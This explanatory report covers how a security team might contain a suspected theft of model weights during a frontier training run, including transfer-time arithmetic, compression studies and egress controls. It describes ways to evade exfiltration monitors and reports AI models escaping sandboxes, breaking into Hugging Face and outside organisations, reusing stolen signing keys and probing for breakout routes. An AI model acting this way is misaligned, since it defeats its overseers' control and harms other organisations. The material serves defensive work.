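# Containing a suspected theft of model weights during a training run

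## Why a suspected theft during training is hard to contain

Training a frontier AI model, one among the most capable available, takes many thousands of specialised processors (GPUs) running together for weeks or months. This produces the model's weights, a very long list of learned numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission and without the restrictions placed on paying customers. A thief can steal a copy before training ends, because the cluster saves copies of the unfinished model from the first days of the run.

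A security team that sees signs of weight theft during a training run can cut network connections, stop the training job, isolate the cluster, or keep quiet and watch. Each option has drawbacks, and how serious they are depends on what the cluster holds and how it connects to outside systems.

### What a thief needs, and what he can leave behind

Training adjusts a model's weights, also called parameters, in small steps that each make the model slightly better at its task. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters, a size chosen for illustration, fill 4 terabytes (TB). RAND (2024), the research institute whose study of weight security remains the standard reference, also put the frontier models of the time in the terabyte range.

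The cluster periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which training can resume after a crash. A checkpoint is much larger than the weights alone. Most large runs compute with 2-byte weights but also keep a 4-byte master copy of each, so that rounding does not erase very small adjustments. The optimizer, the algorithm that decides each adjustment, commonly keeps two 4-byte running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients (the directions in which it should move) and one of their squares. Together these take about 14 bytes per parameter, or 28 TB for the example model.

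A thief needs only the weights to run the model, so they can leave behind the optimizer state, which accounts for 24 of those 28 TB. The optimizer state is needed only to continue the run exactly as the developer would have. Rounding each weight to a single byte shrinks the copy further, from 4 TB to 2 TB, usually with little loss of quality. An alarm triggered only by transfers the size of a full checkpoint would miss either copy.

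A thief who has the weights needs little else to run the model. RAND names two further requirements: computing power and the architecture, the design into which the weights fit. In 2024 it put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The thief also avoids the cost of training, for which RAND cites $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, worries less about the lost money than about the fact that the holder of stolen weights can remove the safety training and use the model for any purpose.

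Weights stolen partway through a training run lack the remaining training, so a copy taken early is nearly useless. A thief who copies them late in the run gets most of the capability, possibly from a model that has not yet had any safety training.

### Where the copies are

Every working GPU in the run holds weights in its memory, but usually only a slice of them, because a model of this size does not fit on one processor. An intruder who reads the memory of a single machine gets a fragment and has to collect the other slices elsewhere. Checkpoint storage is a more convenient target because it holds all the slices together, often in several successive versions. There are further copies on the evaluation servers, where staff test the model's progress, and on inference servers, which run the model to produce output. Developers may also keep backups at another site or with a cloud provider.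 Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, a practice she expected to become less common.

RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among 38 ways to get at a model's weights, and warns that one such copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. Sealing off the training cluster therefore protects the weights only if the response team knows where all the other copies are.

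Three networks serve the cluster. The GPU fabric carries the partial results that GPUs exchange at every training step. It is by far the fastest, and in the usual design it has no route to the internet. The front-end network connects the machines to storage, to the engineers who use them and to the outside. The management network connects administrators to a small separate controller in each server, through which they can restart or reconfigure the machine even when its operating system is down. Egress, the traffic that leaves the cluster or the company, normally runs over the front-end network, so a team would look there first for departing weights, but it would also have to check the management network. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a proposal for scrambling the layout of weights in GPU memory, describes how a hostile tenant on shared infrastructure could reach that memory over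 either network. The paper adds that even NVIDIA's confidential computing, a hardware feature that restricts who may read GPU memory, leaves the weights in it unencrypted.

How much outside traffic a run needs depends on the kind of training. In pretraining, the long first phase, the model learns from a stored dataset. Once the data is on the cluster's own storage, the job could in principle run without an internet connection, although remote staff and monitoring services tend to keep some connections open. In reinforcement learning (RL) training, the model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and learns from the scores. The programs that host and score those attempts may run on other machines, at another company or on the open internet. The inference servers that generate the attempts also need updated weights repeatedly, so complete copies of the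 model routinely cross the network. A thief's transfer is therefore harder to spot during RL training, and cutting the connections to stop it may also break the training.

The team also cannot assume that a system is isolated because its designers meant it to be. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) describes 141,006 cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's Claude model was supposed to have no internet access. An error left a few of them connected, and from April 2026 on the model broke into outside organisations. Anthropic noticed only when it audited its testing in July. These incidents happened during evaluations, but RL training with tools relies on similar barriers.

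### Containment, eviction and the dilemma

Security teams use "containment" to mean stopping a breach from growing while the intruder still has some access, and "eviction" to mean removing all of that access, including backdoors and stolen credentials. The intruder may be an outside attacker, an insider, or an AI agent acting without authority. The team can begin containment with much less information than it needs for eviction, which requires knowing the scope of compromise, meaning every machine, account and dataset the intruder has reached. If the team misses one account, the intruder can come back through it.

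The difficulty also depends on how far the theft has gone and how sure the team is. A theft is suspected when the signs fit copying but could also have an innocent explanation. For example, a large night-time transfer to an unfamiliar address may come from an intruder or from an engineer's badly configured backup. A theft is ongoing when the team has established that someone is copying weights and that no complete copy has left yet. It is confirmed when a usable copy is outside the developer's control. Containment cannot recover that copy, but it is still worthwhile because it can keep the thief from getting later, better checkpoints. Decisions are hardest when a theft is only suspected, because the team has the least evidence but could still prevent the loss by acting.

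If the team acts at the first sign of theft, it may idle a very expensive cluster over a false alarm. If the alarm is real, the disruption may warn the intruder, who can then hurry, cover their tracks or fall back on access the team has not found. If the team waits, it can learn more about the intrusion but may lose the weights in the meantime. Waiting too long is harder to undo than halting unnecessarily, because a halted run can usually resume from its last checkpoint, at some cost, but nobody can recall a stolen copy.

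### Who might want the weights

State intelligence services are the leading suspects. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda written mainly by staff of RAND and the security firm Irregular, calls weights priority targets for these services. The experts consulted for it consistently reported that states were actively targeting American AI capabilities. The paper discloses that Irregular sells security services to AI laboratories, which is a reason to discount the paper's urgency somewhat.

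There is better evidence that rivals want frontier capabilities than that they have stolen model weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the three agencies warned that six China-based AI firms had run large distillation campaigns against American models. Distillation means training one's own model on the outputs of someone else's, which produces an imitation without taking the original weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes how major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest those outputs. These campaigns show that rivals will go to some trouble for frontier capabilities, but they may also suggest a lower risk of theft, since a firm that gets much of what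 it wants through customer accounts has less reason to risk a break-in.

Insiders can steal model weights without breaking in. Thiergart recalls an engineer at Google, a company known for strong security, who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. She also argues that developers should treat their own AI systems as a new type of insider threat. That threat was largely a forecast in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI said models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold them. They had then compromised parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models attacked another company's systems and did not steal their own weights, so the case is better evidence of an AI intruder's abilities than of its aims.

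### How well developers are protected

RAND's study sorts defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level can probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of RAND's measures for that level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls and access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights on servers only; monitoring of copies across the network |
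| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights; interfaces that hinder copying; decoy systems |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on the rate of output; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND's security levels for model weights run from SL1 to SL5 and include protection against insiders only from SL3 upward. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. In 2024, it judged that no one could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

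Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and some were still well below the rest. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading companies broadly at SL3. The two estimates are consistent with slow progress, but Thiergart offered hers as a personal judgement, and developers publish too little about their defences for outsiders to check either one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and finds weight security among the common components, but these commitments don't show what defences the companies have built.

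If SL3 is about right, a developer facing an intruder who works for a capable state should not count on its barriers to stop the theft. Whether the weights are stolen then depends a good deal on how the developer responds.

### The public record

No theft of weights from a frontier training run in progress is publicly documented. Alper reported for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few thefts of model weights were known when Representative Ro Khanna asked five American AI companies in autumn 2026 for data on attempts to steal theirs. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cited Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both were finished models that the developer had already shared with selected outsiders.

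In other incidents, outsiders came close to model weights but, as far as anyone has disclosed, did not reach them. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that no training data or algorithms are believed to have leaked. In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they used a contractor's access and guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits. The group could send requests to the model but did not hold a copy, and a congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Latta notes that this was "not model-weight theft". International Business Times' *Hackers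 Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached private OpenAI code in September 2026 as part of security testing.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no thefts have happened. OpenAI told its staff and board about the forum breach within months but did not tell the public. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Too few cases are therefore known to estimate how often such thefts happen or how often any response succeeds.

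Published technical defences do not fully cover training. Jain and colleagues built theirs for models in service and leave training-time defences to future work. They reason that weights in training are short-lived and confined to a few tightly managed clusters, whereas a model in service sits unchanged for long periods on rented machines. This describes GPU memory during pretraining well. It fits checkpoints less well, because they are stable files by design, and RL training less well, because part of the cluster does the same work as a serving system.

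Responders also have no playbook for a theft during a live training run. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked incident response playbooks for AI third among the ten most cost-effective things the field could still produce. For now, a response team has to adapt ordinary intrusion response methods, which were developed for office networks and customer databases, to a target of several terabytes that changes with every training step.

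## Estimating whether the theft can still be stopped

When an alert arrives, the response team has to estimate how likely it is that someone is stealing the weights and how long it would take to get a complete copy out. Both estimates will be rough, and the team has to consider them together. If the suspicion is weak, the team can wait for more evidence when a complete copy would take a month to transfer, but not when it would take two hours.

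### The signals and their innocent causes

Four signals are likely to start an investigation. All of them also have ordinary causes on a busy cluster.

| Signal | Innocent causes | A useful first check |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual egress volume | Replication between sites; a backup; a dataset on its way to a contractor | Does the company control the destination, and did anyone schedule the transfer? |
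| Unexpected checkpoint reads | A new evaluation job; a restart after a crash; conversion of the weights for inference servers | Does the job scheduler list a job for the machine and account involved? |
| Misuse of a service account (a login meant for programs) | A script that moved to a new machine; an engineer who borrowed the account for a repair | Can the account's owner explain the login? |
| A tip from outside | A hoax; an extortion bluff; an imitation model mistaken for the original | Can the source supply something that only a holder of the weights could have? |

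Checkpoint reads are the most useful of these because a thief has to read the weights before sending them, so the team may get an alert before any data has left. An egress alert comes later, and may never come if the thief sends the data slowly. But clusters usually delete old checkpoints to free up space, so a thief who needs weeks has to keep a private copy somewhere inside the network. An unexplained file of several hundred gigabytes is a strong sign of theft.

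Account misuse is common in real intrusions, but signs of it are hard to interpret. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 major incidents, found that weaknesses in logins and permissions played a material part in nearly 90% of investigations. Attackers more often logged in with stolen credentials than broke in. They also use those credentials quickly. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) reports an average of 8 minutes across 27 cases in which malware had collected the passwords. AI agents make suspicious activity harder to interpret. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) found that agents now set off 2.5 times as many of the security company's detection leads as people do. A developer whose own agents run jobs and move files all day should expect many harmless logins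 that look strange.

Tips from outside are fairly common. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that organisations were the first to detect the evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. In nearly half, they first heard from someone else. Tips tend to be either worthless or very bad news, because an outsider who has really seen the weights has seen them outside the company.

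The evidence will seldom all be in one place. Palo Alto Networks' investigators often discovered afterwards that the signs had been in the logs, scattered across systems that did not share data. On a training cluster, the storage system records who read a checkpoint, the scheduler records which jobs should have been running, and the network equipment records what data left the cluster. A team that can match these records within minutes will settle most false alarms quickly, and it won't lose much of the time left to stop a real theft by having to ask three departments for them.

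### Why a single alert is weak evidence

Suppose that on any given day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a theft is under way, and that an alarm goes off on 90% of the days with a theft and 1% of the days without one. In 100,000 days there would be 100 with a theft, and the alarm would go off on 90 of them. It would also go off on 999 of the 99,900 days without a theft. Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, or about 8%, would be real. Most alerts would be false, even though the alarm is a good one, because days without a theft are so much more common.

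A second alarm with the same error rates would raise the probability from 8% to 89% if the two were independent, but often they are not. A single harmless event, such as a new evaluation job at a contractor's site, can set off both the checkpoint alarm and the egress alarm. A login from an unfamiliar machine by an account with no job to run would be stronger evidence than the second alarm, because the evaluation job would not explain it.

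The assumed chance of a theft on a given day, before any alert, matters as much as the quality of the alarm, and nobody knows what it should be. If it is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the same single alert means a 48% probability of theft. A developer whose government has just warned it about a particular group could reasonably start from 1 in 100.

CrowdStrike reports that its threat hunters get more than 14 million detection leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, roughly one for every 142,000 leads. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance between leads and findings, because software discards most leads before a person sees them and many leads can belong to one intrusion, but it still shows that raw signals need a lot of sorting to produce a finding.

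Kutscher nevertheless advises security teams to treat minor alerts as urgent, because a routine malware infection can give a more serious intruder a way in. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since an 8% chance of losing the weights is far too high to leave overnight and looking up a job number takes almost no effort.

### How long a copy takes to leave

The time a copy needs follows from a simple formula:

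time = size / (compression factor × egress rate)

The example model's weights fill 4 TB, or 32 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), a small part of what a large data centre can send, copying them takes 32,000 seconds, or about 8.9 hours. If the thief first compresses the weights fourfold, copying them takes about 2.2 hours.

| Egress rate | Uncompressed (4 TB) | Compressed fourfold (1 TB) | Compressed sixteenfold (250 GB) |
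|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 8.9 hours | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 3.7 days | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 37 days | 9 days | 2.3 days |

The egress rate is the part of the formula that a developer can most easily control, and capping it lengthens the copying time in proportion. Without a cap, the thief chooses the rate, and a faster transfer finishes sooner but is easier to notice. The thief can also split the copy over several routes, so the team should add up all unexplained traffic.

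During an incident, the more pressing figure is the time left. Suppose the team discovers a transfer to an unknown address that has been running at 1 Gbit/s for a little over an hour and has sent 500 GB so far. If the weights are uncompressed, the thief has an eighth of them and needs another 7.8 hours. If they are compressed fourfold, the thief has half and needs another 67 minutes. If they are compressed sixteenfold, the copy was complete half an hour ago and the thief is now sending something else. The team can measure the volume and the rate, but it has to guess the compression factor because a competent thief will encrypt the data.

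The formula covers only theft over a network. An insider can carry out a 4 TB copy on a pocket-sized drive without triggering any egress alarm.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

Existing methods can compress a model about fourfold while keeping it close to its original quality. These methods serve companies that want to run the compressed model quickly and cheaply. A thief can accept a slower procedure, because the stolen model only has to work after it has been transferred and repaired. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much further a model can be compressed if it can be repaired afterwards.

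Researchers divided the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a shared codebook, and encoded the remaining error the same way. To restore the model, they rebuilt full-size weights from the codebook and trained them briefly on ordinary text. They tested this on two small open Qwen2 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

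| Model | Bits per weight | Approximate compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

In the paper's main result, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits. Brown and colleagues call this sixteenfold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is about 14. The repair took 1 billion tokens of training, roughly 0.01% of what the original model needed. Random weights that went through the same repair scored no better than chance, so the knowledge came from the compressed copy, not from the extra training.

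The MMLU score understates the damage. The same compressed model became worse at predicting ordinary web text, with its average error (log loss) rising from 3.28 to 3.69. The 7-billion-parameter model lost far more on MMLU, 22 points at elevenfold compression, but Brown and colleagues gave it only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model got. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress or this one needed more repair training.

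Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They found that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold, but this figure is based only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. They lacked the resources to run full evaluations, so the figure is not evidence that such a copy would work. They also didn't test a model of frontier size, or one whose abilities come largely from RL training. A response team could reasonably plan for eightfold to sixteenfold compression as a bad case and treat 160-fold as speculation.

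The study also estimates how long a theft would take if the intruder controls a public-facing server but the developer inspects all outgoing traffic, so the intruder has to hide the weights in responses to accounts they control. The estimate assumes a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, up to 200,000 accounts receiving hidden data every day, and a tenth of each response available to carry it. It also assumes 32-fold compression, which Brown and colleagues call extreme. With text responses only, an uncompressed copy would take about 6,000 days and a compressed one 188 days. If each account also receives one image a day, the uncompressed copy would take 118 days and the compressed one under four. Adding half an hour of speech per account cuts the compressed copy's time to about four and a half hours.

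Brown and colleagues assume that the developer has a 0.1% chance per day of noticing the theft. In the text-only case, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from about 0.2% to 83%. They list as limitations that the daily chance stays the same however much the thief sends, and that the defender might notice the computing work of compression. They add that the load on inference servers varies so much that it could hide this work. A pretraining job runs more evenly, so unexplained work on its machines should be easier to spot.

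Developers can do little to make weights harder to compress. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, the time needed to steal it rose by only 3% to 10%, which would add less than an hour to the nine-hour copy.

### Leaks through the model's outputs

An inference server must send out responses, so the developer cannot close this channel without shutting down the service. An unfinished model has no public users, but during RL training its attempts at tasks may still leave the cluster. An intruder who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in text that looks normal.

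In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose detecting data hidden in a model's responses by replaying them. A language model uses random numbers to pick each token, and anyone who knows the seed for those numbers can repeat the choice. A second, trusted server runs the same prompt with the same seed and compares the tokens. Hidden data would make some of them differ, but so can tiny rounding errors when two tokens are almost tied. The detector has to tolerate differences caused by rounding, and an intruder can hide data within that tolerance.

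For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, this left the intruder with less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity and slowed the theft more than 200-fold. Stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Rinberg and colleagues note that a model stolen over months or years may be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is even more likely to be obsolete, because the developer will soon have surpassed it. The paper reports a false-alarm rate below 1% in its abstract but 0.01% in its introduction. This difference determines whether a system that checks millions of responses is usable.

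If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 250 independent checks have a 92% chance of producing at least one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that limits this risk. It uses trusted traffic to estimate how often innocent responses contain differences and how large these are. It then keeps a running score that starts at one, rises when a response contains a suspicious difference and falls when it does not. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. The chance of any false alarm is mathematically guaranteed to stay below 1% however long the monitor runs, as long as the traffic remains like the trusted traffic.

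Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. When the intruder did not know the seed, the monitor raised the alarm in all 1,000 simulated streams per model, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. It never raised the alarm on innocent traffic. Between 41% and 87% of innocent responses contained at least one difference, so an alarm triggered by any difference would go off constantly. Their version of the earlier detector went off almost that often, but the comparison is a little harsh because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence over time.

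An intruder who knows the seed can better evade the monitor by altering only tokens that were almost tied. On one of the four models, the monitor caught none of these leaks within 250 responses at any of the rates tested. The missed leaks carried at most a few hundredths of a bit per token. At that rate, leaking 4 TB would take about a thousand trillion tokens, or about 66 trillion after sixteenfold compression. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the monitor can slow the theft of a whole model but cannot prevent the theft of small secrets. For example, an intruder could leak a password this way and use it to get back in later.

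The monitor may have to relearn what normal traffic looks like when the model, prompts or serving software change. Both studies tested fixed models, but in RL training the weights change constantly. The method is therefore unproven for a live training run, though it is promising for a finished model in service.

### How fast intruders move

An intruder usually starts on some other machine and must reach the weights before the transfer can begin. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average breakout time, from the first compromised machine to the next, at 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, and the fastest at 27 seconds. Expansión's *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA y pueden requerir solo 27 segundos* (2026) reports that the average was 48 minutes a year earlier, and that the average includes only incidents where CrowdStrike saw the intruder move to another machine.

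Other measures have also fallen. Palo Alto Networks found that attackers in the fastest cases needed 72 minutes from first access to exfiltration. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) defines these as the fastest quarter and gives the previous year's figure as 285 minutes. Kutscher reports a median of 22 seconds between a first break-in and the hand-over to a second criminal group, though Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that this pattern appeared in only 9% of investigations.

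*AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that by November 2026 CrowdStrike was moving away from breakout time altogether, because AI agents leave hardly any gap to measure. In one intrusion at an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the defences blocked its first attempt, and 17 minutes later it had taken credentials from the server that controls the network's logins. A CrowdStrike executive told Columbus that agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person. The companies behind these figures all sell faster detection. Their data comes mostly from ordinary corporate networks, and nobody has published comparable times for training clusters.

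Defenders are often much slower. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit, published its response times after AI agents attacked it in September 2026. Columbus reports that the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. In those 28 hours, a thief sending at 1 Gbit/s could have taken the uncompressed 4 TB three times. At 10 Mbit/s, the thief could have taken about half of a copy compressed sixteenfold.

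The size of the weights gives the defender time. A thief can take a customer database within minutes of reaching it, whereas a terabyte takes hours even on a fast line. This advantage disappears if the intruder has been inside for a long time, as spies often have. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days between break-in and discovery for all intrusions, and 122 days for espionage. In 122 days a thief could send the full 4 TB at about 3 Mbit/s, less than one high-definition video stream. Because states are the leading suspects, the team should not assume that the intrusion began shortly before the first alert.

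### What containment can still achieve

If the copying has not begun, containment can prevent the loss entirely. In this case, the intruder may control an account or a machine, but the storage logs show no unexplained checkpoint reads or unknown copies elsewhere. The time left is the time the intruder needs to reach the weights plus the transfer time, and only the transfer time is predictable.

If copying is still under way, containment can keep the thief from getting a usable model. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. This is plausible, since every layer depends on the ones before it, but they did not test how much a thief could do with, say, 95% of the weights. Stopping a transfer near its end is therefore less certain to help than stopping it halfway. The team also has to find the thief's private copy, if there is one, or the transfer can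 resume over another route.

After the copy is finished, containment can still protect the optimizer state, later checkpoints, and the code and credentials stored nearby. The team can also preserve evidence of which checkpoint was copied and when, since the checkpoint determines how capable the stolen model is. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that could help, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy originated. It survived further training, but they did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it.

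Very often the team will not know which of these situations it is in. Kutscher warns that many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, while some intruders have stayed for nearly 400 days. Still, the team can often put a limit on the loss. Suppose it can establish that the account was first misused three days ago and that unexplained egress never exceeded 10 Mbit/s in total. At most 324 GB can have left over the network. That rules out a complete copy at fourfold compression, which needs 1 TB, but not one at sixteenfold, which needs 250 GB. Containment can then probably still protect the model, though a thief willing to accept a damaged copy may already have reduced the developer's lead. If the logs cannot support such a limit, the team has to allow for the possibility that the weights are already gone, but still act as if the theft can be stopped.

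## Cutting the cluster's connections to the outside

A response team that thinks the thief does not yet have a complete copy can usually slow or stop a network transfer within minutes. The measures range from limiting outgoing traffic to disconnecting the whole site. Stricter measures close more routes but also cut off more of what the training job and its operators need.

The table lists the measures from mildest to most drastic. The times are rough estimates for a team that has written the rules in advance. An unprepared team should expect hours instead of minutes.

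| Measure | Time to apply | Time to undo | Cloud provider's part on a rented cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the egress rate | Minutes | Minutes | None if the customer runs the gateway |
| Block one destination | Minutes | Minutes | None |
| Revoke credentials to checkpoint storage | Minutes, plus the life of open sessions | Hours, while staff issue new credentials | Must restrict its own staff's access |
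| Deny all egress by default | Minutes | Minutes for the rule, days or weeks for the exceptions | Usually none |
| Close remote administration | Minutes for staff logins, longer for server controllers | Hours | Must close its own access |
| Isolate the whole site | Minutes with staff on site, otherwise hours | Hours to days | Must disconnect lines and shared equipment |

### Capping the egress rate

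An egress cap limits how much data can leave the cluster per second, which slows a theft but doesn't stop it. In the earlier example, the thief is sending at 1 Gbit/s and has 500 GB left to copy, which gives the team 67 minutes. A cap of 10 Mbit/s would extend that to 4.6 days, which may be long enough to find the thief's account and any private copy.

The team can work out the cap it needs by rearranging the transfer formula:

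cap = size / (compression factor × time the team wants)

If the thief compresses the example model's 4 TB sixteenfold, copying it out takes 30 days at a cap of 0.77 Mbit/s. Kutscher's median time to discover espionage was 122 days. To make the transfer take that long, the cap would have to be about 0.19 Mbit/s, at which sending a 3 MB photo takes two minutes. The cap must apply to the cluster's total traffic, not to each machine separately.

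A job can still fetch data and software under a cap on outgoing traffic, but a very low cap also slows downloads because the receiving machine has to keep confirming what has arrived. The cap slows large outgoing transfers the most. Copying the 28 TB checkpoint to a backup site at 10 Mbit/s would take about 260 days, so the developer has to suspend such backups or exempt them from the cap. A thief may be able to use the exemption too.

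Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards in its own safety policy. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes egress bandwidth controls, one of more than 100 new security measures, as preliminary and experimental. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block a transfer that uses unusual bandwidth. Anthropic expected to lower the bandwidth limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed, even after compromising much of the rest of the company's systems. The work also had an immediate benefit, because finding out what data was leaving and how helped staff detect and respond to threats.

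Neither this document nor the shorter announcement from Anthropic gives a specific rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the limits would delay a thief by hours or by months. The safeguards also weren't meant to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic also planned to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls and ways to bypass them, so some evidently existed.

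In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a technical report saying that it was restricting its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations and monitoring those connections for signs of exfiltration and unusual volumes. The report mentions no fixed cap on the volume of outbound data and gives no figures. A cap would also slow a thief who can send data through an approved destination, whom the list alone would not stop.

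### Blocking a destination and revoking access to checkpoints

If the team sees a large transfer to one unfamiliar address, it can block that address at the cluster's gateway. This usually disrupts very little. It is also an easy way to test a weak suspicion, because if the transfer was a legitimate backup, the engineer running it will probably complain when it fails. The team needs to be more careful if the address belongs to a large cloud storage service, since the developer's own jobs may use the same service.

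A capable thief can get around such a block quickly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder whose control channel moved itself between public services. OpenAI's first notice about the same intrusion (2026) lists code-paste sites, screenshot services and other web tools that its models had used. Blocking any one of these would have left the others available and could have warned the intruder.

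Revoking credentials to checkpoint storage stops the thief from using those accounts to read more data, but does not affect data already copied to another machine. The training job needs the same storage, so if the team revokes the job's own account, the next attempt to save a checkpoint will fail. Depending on the software, the job then crashes or continues without saving, and a later crash would lose all progress since the last checkpoint. The team can instead give the job a new account that can write checkpoints but not read them, since the job needs to read them only if it restarts.

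Revocation does not always take effect at once, because many systems issue temporary credentials that work until they expire. The team therefore also has to end open sessions. It has to replace signing keys as well as passwords, because an intruder who has stolen the key that signs credentials can issue new ones. OpenAI reports that this happened on its own systems in July 2026, when agents found a signing key that other agents had stolen six days earlier, and used it to regain administrator access.

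Access is easier to revoke when few people have it permanently. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A response team therefore has fewer forgotten accounts to find.

### Denying all egress, and what training still needs

Under a default-deny rule, the gateway drops all outgoing traffic except to destinations the team has approved, so the team doesn't need to know where the thief is sending the data. How much the rule disrupts training depends mainly on the kind of training.

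A pretraining job can often continue after the cut if its dataset and checkpoints are on the cluster's own storage. Each training step uses only that storage and the GPU fabric, neither of which needs the internet.

The software around the job is more likely to cause trouble. The job may renew its storage login through an identity service outside the cluster, or stall when a hosted monitoring service stops responding. Some dependencies only show up when a server fails, as happens often on a cluster with many thousands of GPUs, and its replacement needs to download software from outside. The job would then keep running after the cut until the next hardware fault. A job that streams its training data from remote storage will stop much sooner, once it has used up its local data.

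Tasks in RL training with tools often need outside connections. OpenAI describes the service that, during training and evaluation, gave its models a computer with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. Some tasks were meant to run without internet access. Others could fetch web pages through a controlled cache, or software through an internal mirror, a server that keeps copies of public packages. After the cluster is cut off, a cache or mirror can still supply what it already holds, but requests for anything new will fail.

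These failures may not stop the job, which can be worse than a crash because the model keeps attempting tasks it can no longer solve and learns from the resulting scores. In May 2026, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It searched at length for a solution and tried to break out through the package mirror. OpenAI later found that the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion had probed their environment most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. In some cases, training had rewarded this probing.

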